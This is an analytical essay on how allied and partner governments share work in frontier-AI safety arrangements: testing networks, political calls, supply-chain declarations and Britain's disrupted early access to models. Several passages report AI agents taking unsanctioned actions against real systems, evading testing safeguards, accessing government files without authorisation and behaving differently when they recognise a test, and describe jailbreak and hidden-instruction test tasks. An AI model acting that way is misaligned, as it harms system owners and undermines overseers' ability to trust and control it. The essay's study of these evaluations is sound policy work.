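# Will Allied and Partner States Accept Defined Roles in Joint Frontier-AI Safety Arrangements?

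## What are partner governments being asked to do, and who has agreed so far?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which write software, do advanced mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few firms build them, mostly in the United States and China. Since late 2024, governments have drawn up a series of joint arrangements to make these models safer. All of these arrangements rely on partner states, meaning governments other than those of the United States and China that take on part of the work. Some partner states, such as Japan, are US treaty allies, while others, such as India, have traditionally stayed out of blocs.

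The concentration in two countries is mostly a matter of computing power. California's 2025 frontier-model law, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, so a developer who wants to reach it in four months needs about ten thousand chips running in parallel, and the electricity and money to run them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada as the boundary cases elsewhere. Both firms train general-purpose models, but published estimates put them below California's threshold.

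Talent is less scarce outside the two countries. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) counts 87 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working elsewhere. It also says that European and like-minded states could probably pool enough computing power for a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up after that would take much more investment. This is still only a proposal. A partner state must ordinarily govern what Schwab and colleagues describe as "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax."

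A government that offers to help test American models may not even be able to use them, because Washington can cut off foreign access. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported. At the Group of Seven summit in France the following week, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed US officials' view that such models are dangerous but criticised the order as nationalist.

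### The work, and degrees of acceptance

The requests to partner states cover testing, export control and incident response.

In testing, outside evaluators get access to a model and try to find out what harm it could do, such as helping someone make a weapon, breaking into a network, or escaping its operators' control. Pre-deployment testing happens before release, while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Several governments have set up AI security institutes (called "safety institutes" in some countries) to do this testing, and Britain's AISI is the best known. A partner can supply evaluators and expertise, but not the model itself.

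Export control is different because partners hold things that Washington needs. A government requires firms to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad, and refuses it when the goods would end up with an adversary. This works best at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that few firms or countries control. The Dutch company ASML occupies one because it makes advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the Financial Times that chip designs, chipmaking equipment and the ports that ship chips may all be in different countries, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). If the Netherlands licenses freely, an American ban on the same kind of machine is much less effective.

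Incident response means noticing that something has gone wrong, warning others, and containing the damage. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 AISI published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An agent that breaks out of a test in one country can reach a server in another within seconds, and the server's owner would want to be warned.

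A role here is a specified task that a government undertakes for others, such as leading a test of a named model, licensing exports of a listed machine, or relaying a warning to a list of contacts within a day. "Promoting trusted AI" isn't a role, because nobody could say afterwards whether a government had done it.

A government can accept a role at five levels, from least to most demanding. The first is to sign a text, as India did with the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. The second is to take part, as Kenya does in the meetings of an international network of AI testers. The third is to fund and staff the work, as Britain does with AISI. The fourth is to write the duty into law, as the European Union has done for the evaluation of powerful models. The fifth is to keep to the duty even when doing so harms the country's own interests, as a Dutch government would do if it kept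 refusing licences for ASML's machines after Beijing had retaliated.

Governments do not always take these steps in order. The Netherlands attended the first summit of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025 without signing its declaration, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026), and joined later.

### The Network and the two calls

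The oldest of the arrangements is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which dates from November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Announcing the new name after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government described the Network's purpose as shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. The members trade methods and have run some tests jointly. The announcement does not oblige any of them to test a particular model, share a result or act on one. Britain was the only member to leave the San Diego meeting with a named role, Network Coordinator.

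The political texts came later and closer together. On 21 September 2026, twenty-two leaders from twenty states and the European Commission published a short appeal (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and lists the first signatories. The leaders first cite recent events in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission, then make a separate request to each of several audiences.

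Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

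The Call for Control gives little detail about who should do what. The leaders use the word "mandatory" but do not say who would compel compliance. They address companies, most of which lie outside their jurisdiction. Only the request to governments applies to the signatories themselves, and it has no date, contact point or definition of a serious incident. The Call proposes only to "explore" the UN institution. It does have a broad range of signatories. Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and Kazakhstan signed alongside Germany and Canada, and the promise of access to evaluation for all regions probably helped persuade them.

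Macron's meeting on 9 November, which went into more detail, drew about fifty people, some by video, and produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten firms that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society bodies signed as well.

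Firms make the most definite promises in the Paris call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), based on the French presidency's communiqué, reports that developers will disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

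Some tasks are common to all the signatories. They will set up a shared evaluation framework that draws on the Network and pays special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and improve early warning of serious incidents. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

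A whistleblower channel counts as a defined role because one can check whether it exists. Most of the other commitments depend on follow-up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French communiqué had neither a timetable nor penalties, and the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The firms' signatures are still useful to partner governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and they made these promises in a text that Washington did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign it either. A partner that cannot get an access agreement from the US government may get some access from the developer, as long as Washington does not forbid it, and the June order shows that it might.

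### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The supply-chain texts have a different origin and tone. On 12 December 2025 the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* described as non-binding. In the version printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories first commit to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, then recall President Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy". The copy on a Lithuanian government website omits the reference to Trump and goes straight from the opening sentence to supply chains, which makes it easier for a European government to sign.

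In March 2026, EU member states turned down the Commission's request to open talks on joining Pax Silica, InfoCom reported, while the EU was preparing a plan to reduce its dependence on others for technology. But the EU joined in June, together with Germany and Greece, at a ceremony in Washington described in ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). The Commission called the declaration a political statement without legal force that would not interfere with the EU's internal decisions, according to a Euronews report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. French critics in the same report spoke of an attempt to "colonize Europe".

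Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the initiative after the June summit. He is optimistic about its prospects but also records the usual complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States, and odd in its membership, since Canada and Mexico are not members.

Ten of the members also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026. The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today reprinted the text with the State Department's statement. Most of the declaration defines terms. It counts goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains as sensitive technologies if their theft or illicit transfer would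 give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their misuse could seriously endanger the participants' security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, logistics, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them, where disruption, hostile control or exposure of data would do significant harm.

These definitions could cover nearly anything. They define items by the consequences of their theft ("whose theft... would confer"), so two governments can accept the same wording and disagree about which products it covers. The signatories agreed on no common control list and no binding export regime, as ifeng observes. They affirm that safeguarding these things is "a shared endeavor", but they speak of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each state's export law unchanged. The documents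 also use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, which has been the US government's name for artificial intelligence since an executive order by Trump, according to Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains*. According to a footnote, the term refers to artificial intelligence for some participants, and it does not mean AI beyond human ability in these documents.

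The signatories resolved to create working groups. The State Department proposed five: on pro-innovation policy, on adoption of AI in key sectors, on supply-chain cooperation, on "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs, and on security and resilience. The Declaration assigns no role to any signatory, and any roles that come out of it will come from these groups. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, who heads the National AI Directorate in the Israeli prime minister's office, already foresees "a pivotal role" for his country and offers its experience in defence and cybersecurity.

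The closest Pax Silica comes to specifying a partner's task is in Panama, which did not sign in San Francisco. The State Department wants to pay for a cargo-verification system there called the "Silicon Highway". It would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, check shipments cryptographically, and use AI to estimate risk, so that trusted cargo moves faster and inspectors can concentrate on the rest. National authorities would still make customs decisions. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the department had spoken of up to $50 million, but the public funding notice showed an estimated total of zero. In mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the award, though it notes that a failed search of public records does not prove that no award exists. In the records it examined, a larger Pax Silica Fund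 of $250 million was an announced intention. These are American funds, and the difficulty of tracing even the sponsor's contribution is a reason not to assume that partners have paid in.

This may not count as safety work. The San Francisco signatories made no agreement on testing models for dangerous abilities, and their stated aims are prosperity and economic security. The first working group is about pro-innovation policy, and InfoCom reports that Helberg, touring Europe in March, said rules such as the EU's AI Act kill innovation. The case for counting it is that access to advanced chips determines who can train a frontier model, so a coalition that controls the chips has some say over which developers exist and under whose laws they operate. That argument holds only if the partners restrict the flow of chips, which the Declaration does not oblige them to do. The Declaration belongs with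 the other texts because Washington presses partners harder for this work than for any other.

### Who signed what

In the table, a "yes" under Pax Silica means The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named the government as a member in June. Bean's count is higher than the number of governments named there, so a dash in this column is weak evidence that a government is not a member. The columns for the Call for Control and the Paris call show the first signatories.

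| Government | Network | Pax Silica | Call for Control | Paris call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Singapore | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| United Arab Emirates | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Japan | yes | yes | – | attended | yes |
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | – | attended | yes |
| United States | yes | yes | – | attended | yes |
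| South Korea | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| India | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Israel | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Qatar | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Canada | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| France | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Kenya | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| European Union | yes | yes | yes (Commission) | – | expected (Commission) |
| Netherlands | – (through the EU) | yes | yes | yes | expected |
| Germany | – (through the EU) | yes | yes | – | expected |
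| Sweden | – (through the EU) | yes | – | – | expected |
| Finland | – (through the EU) | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Norway | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Bahrain | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Kazakhstan | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Spain | – (through the EU) | – | yes | – | – |
| Iceland, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | – | – | yes | – | – |

Only Australia and Singapore belong to the Network and have signed both the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration. Japan, South Korea and Britain belong to the Network and signed the Declaration, but were not among the Call's first signatories. India signed the Declaration despite its tradition of staying out of blocs, but it does not belong to the Network and was not among the Call's first signatories. Canada belongs to the Network and signed both calls, but did not sign the Declaration.

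No government signed both the Paris call and the San Francisco Declaration, although they were issued six days apart. Most of the gaps can be explained by which governments were present when each text was first offered, without assuming that one camp wants rules for developers and another wants to guard the hardware. Any such camps would overlap, since eight of the Paris call's twenty states were already members of Pax Silica in June, as was the European Union. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands are in Pax Silica and signed the Paris call. Canada's absence from San Francisco is weak evidence of its views, because the Declaration came out of a retreat for Pax Silica participants and Canada is not one of them.

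The refusals in Paris are more informative because those governments were present. The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six signatories, none of them from these four countries, and reports that the European Union had no official representative there.

China is not in the table. The day after the San Francisco Declaration was signed, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked whether it could affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. She replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups (VOA, 2026). The United States and China were also discussing a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet working.

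Some governments marked with a dash may still sign, since the Call for Control and the Paris call both remain open. The dashes for France and Austria, for instance, mean only that they were not on the Call's launch list. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites Helberg telling the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. According to ifeng, some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to regulate. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine participants, but that may describe only the original ceremony, so it doesn't settle whether the Europeans signed. They are best described as expected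 signatories until a government or the Commission confirms a signature.

### What a signature is evidence of

A signature puts a government on record, so its own parliament and its partners can quote the words back to it. Signing may also strain diplomatic relations. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. Australia, South Korea and Japan all trade heavily with China and could foresee such a reaction. Their signing the Declaration is therefore stronger evidence of willingness than their signing a statement that AI should remain under human control, which hardly anyone would dispute.

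Whether a government signed in Paris is poor evidence of what it will do next. Britain did not sign, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the meeting AISI's expertise and promised to put AI at the forefront of the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, Libnanews reports. Sanae Takaichi of Japan pointed to her country's own institute and argued for closer exchange on risk assessment, while insisting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Both governments offered staff and knowledge, which is a larger commitment than a signature, but avoided binding themselves on regulation.

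Domestic law is the better check. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction places a binding duty of evaluation on model developers, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. The paper is a working draft and its dataset predates both calls, so it doesn't cover what the signatories have done since. It does show that most of these countries were then far from having "mandatory pre-deployment testing" in their own law.

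Some practitioners cited by Schwab and colleagues expect voluntary commitments to become firmer in practice as governments share assessments, standards converge, and the market comes to treat the result much like regulation. Some at Chatham House instead think that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The 2026 texts can't yet show which view is right, because most are only a few weeks or months old. Kenya may be an early sign that voluntary commitments can become firmer. It belongs to the Network, signed the Call for Control, and, according to Schwab and colleagues, is drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

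## Will partners share the testing of frontier models?

Partner governments have gone furthest beyond signing texts in testing. All ten members of the Network have joined at least one of its three testing exercises, and Britain regularly examines American models before their developers release them. Britain had refused nothing, but it nearly lost that role in September 2026 because it cannot supply everything a tester needs.

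A tester needs access to the model, secure computers, skilled staff and permission to publish. Access is the hardest to get. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anybody with enough computing power can run it. Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves, and testers use the model through a connection that the developer controls. Testing before release requires a further agreement. When the American and British institutes examined OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they had what the US standards agency NIST called "a limited period of pre-deployment access". They ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI their findings before the public release.

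Computers and staff are easier to obtain. A government can buy isolated machines for AI agents to run code on, and it can hire people. AISI has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology firms, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A smaller institute can borrow people. For one joint exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five outside bodies, including the national science agency's Data61 and an institute at the University of New South Wales, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

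A partner can test models with public weights by itself and publish the results without the developer's consent. To test the newest closed models, it needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer's own government has to tolerate that cooperation. The partner must also follow the terms of access when it publishes results.

### Three joint exercises

The Network's first exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024, avoided the access problem by using Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it and met weekly. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the pilot was meant to teach members how to test jointly, and they knew that two of the three public tests they chose were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

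Three governments tested the same model and got different scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The three teams swapped code and output logs and found that their software extracted answers differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American score was 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3 (the measure combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds). The Americans had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions, so this gap came from testing choices rather than a bug. The teams discussed reporting a range of scores across different methods, but they didn't settle how much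 effort a tester should put into getting a model's best performance, which would matter a great deal if a government ever tied a legal duty to a score.

In the third test, which the Americans ran alone, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The next exercise followed up on this difference. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (10 February 2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leads. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and credits Singapore with leading the work. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, but the United States is not listed.

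The institutes started with about 700 English prompts. Some were harmless, while others sought help with crime or breaches of privacy or copyright, or tried to talk the model out of its safeguards ("jailbreaking"). The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged each answer, and people who knew the language then checked the judgments. Human reviewers found on average 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in languages other than English, and their weakest category was jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages.

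The automated judge was less reliable than the headline scores might suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. In these disagreements, the model typically opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. In one case, someone asked about running a DNA test on another person's lock of hair. The judge passed the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer failed it for helping.

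The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which plan and use software tools rather than only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. The nine participants were the same as before.

For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or file, or handled an ambiguous task by completing it harmlessly or asking for clarification. The larger, closed model passed about 46 per cent of the time and the smaller, open one about 23 per cent. These rates are far below those of the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different, so the drop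 is only suggestive. A fail did not always mean danger, because in some tasks an agent failed when it could not work its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the benign tasks. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two collections, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than anything else. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the agent's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) barely raised the success rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding about budgets may not hold for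 current ones.

### Who did what

Singapore did most of the work in the second and third exercises. It ran the language tests, wrote the guides for reviewers and led the analysis. The other institutes seem to have taken on work they already had the staff to do. Canada reviewed Cantonese, one of the ten languages most spoken in Canadian homes. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. France contributed tasks and tried different instructions for the judge model, and South Korea tested models of different sizes. The United States was not listed as a participant, but it had written the version of one collection of hacking tasks that the others used.

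Partners appear to have volunteered, and the arrangement worked. Leading a strand or reviewing a language is a defined role, but these roles ended with the exercise, and no partner was obliged to take on another.

The participants still could not always say when a factual account of a crime becomes help with committing it, and they disagreed about whether certain tasks were malicious. For example, reviewers might disagree about whether it was fine for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Canada's reviewers translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant as malicious no longer counted as such. Governments that want to recognise each other's results will keep facing such disagreements, since what counts as harm depends partly on national law.

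More important for safety, none of the three exercises determined whether a model would be released. The participants treated the results as secondary to the method. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which of the two models scored worse, though both had public weights. Seah and colleagues identified theirs only by letter. Readers of these reports therefore cannot tell which developer to press for a fix.

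### Agreement on method

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026 after the San Diego meeting, lists eight points on which the Network's members agree. Testers should know why they are testing before they start. They should describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, fit the set-up to the purpose, check the quality of the results, and report each evaluation separately. Non-specialists should be able to follow the main findings. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions, and tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

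Hardly any scientist would object to these. The five open questions are closer to what a working partnership would have to settle. Members had not agreed whether a test must rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. They also had not agreed what information to share. If one institute finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, its partners need enough detail to check the finding, but the same detail would help an attacker.

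Three members then wrote papers on three of these questions, again dividing the work by interest. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. France wrote about setting priorities, and advised institutes to begin with whichever decision a test might change. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding sensitive material such as test sets on weapons or details of successful jailbreaks.

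In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a practical manual for outside evaluators. It advises them to refine their instructions on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reserve the rest for the final score, because tuning a test on the questions used to score it is one of the most common serious mistakes. It also advises them to check automated judges against human judgement, keep full logs, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and look out for models that cheat or behave differently because they recognise a test.

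The manual covers only existing automated tests, mostly of a model's capabilities. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model actually helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These make up much of what a government would want from a tester of frontier models. The Network plans to address agents next. Neither document assigns models to institutes or entitles an institute to access one.

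### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain was the partner least likely to have this problem, because its institute was the first of its kind and had long, though voluntary, relationships with the main developers. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) already reported signs that the British government was leaning away from requiring developers to submit their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to compel developers to do so, and that only legislation could provide it.

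Britain had done well by relying on goodwill until then. The Star reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that developers had used its findings to fix them. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models.

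That month's American restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models did not end the arrangement. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later lifted the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic otherwise offered it only to selected American organisations (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

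Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI but had given it to comparable American bodies. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reported. In the same letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he repeated Anthropic's explanation that no organisation outside the United States had access. Most users outside the United States had also lacked access to Mythos 5, so this doesn't explain why AISI lost its exception.

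The British public therefore had to rely on others' findings about the model. Ticong reports that Anthropic, in its own assessment, found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. An independent tester would be most useful for checking claims like this.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story that Business Standard carried. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood it to cover the models launched two days before the report: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6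 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

It isn't certain that the same request kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that it did, while Mint says more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied. But the request became public more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, and none of these accounts says when it was made. Anthropic may have withheld the model on its own judgment, on a private instruction, or because it expected one.

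Washington's stated reason was security. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, because the developers are American and this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". There is a reasonable case for this. Some recent models can break into other organisations' systems, and that same week Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation. A government that sees such a model first can fix its own weaknesses before more people get access to it.

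The argument is weaker as a reason for keeping AISI out. British hospitals and ministries face the same attacks, and British testers have less time to find the same weaknesses if they must wait for American testers to finish. The official's account of the policy also does not fit well with the minister's in June. If American agencies had always gone first, AISI had always tested models after them, and only the length of the wait had changed. Mint described the request as a change.

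The British government avoided a quarrel, and officials played down the effect. A spokesperson said the risks "do not stop at national borders", that no country could deal with them alone, and that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the developers. The timing was awkward because Burnham was at the United Nations that week, arguing for AISI to have a leading role in AI safety and for a single set of global principles. Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

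On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters, in a summary carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two firms had immediately responded. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for it and credited a gathering of developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, but the gap for Mythos 5.1 was already longer.

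It is not entirely clear what access AISI regained. Narayan said that its scientists were testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident that testing would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

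Britain had taken part, spent money and hired staff, which is more than most partners have done, and it had kept asking for the work. Its role still depended on one decision by a company and another by a foreign government. So a partner that plays only a small part in testing may not have refused a larger one.

### Would another partner or a legal right help?

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work. The two governments will collaborate on security standards that work in both countries. They will share more information, sending sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models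 can do and how to test them.

Britain and Canada have firmly promised only to talk to each other. They are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they name no model, date or lead institute for testing. The arrangement still has some value because it combines Canada's researchers with Britain's testing experience, and either country could pass on a warning that the other had missed. But it gives Britain no new source of frontier models, since Canada's Cohere works below the frontier. If Washington or an American developer withheld a model from both countries' institutes, the institutes could share findings only on older models.

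The European Union, unlike Britain, has a legal right to evaluate AI models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or when the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin in August 2026.

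The EU has some of the staff to use them. Its AI Office was one of the three Network members that ran the hacking tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agreement on method could matter more here than elsewhere. According to a footnote in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's manual, the EU's code of practice already requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and valid beyond the test itself. A shared method would give the Commission a standard to hold developers to.

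Such a right is very useful against a reluctant developer. A company that earns a good part of its revenue in Europe will hesitate to refuse, and it can't drop the arrangement just because relations have cooled. A country with a smaller market would have less leverage. But the right has a gap in the area where the British dispute arose. The Act applies to models that developers offer in the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to no organisation outside the United States, so it is hard to see how the Commission could have demanded access. AISI had no legal right to test the model's predecessor, but did so when that model was also almost entirely confined to American users. Voluntary access can therefore come earlier and reach further than a legal claim, though it may not last.

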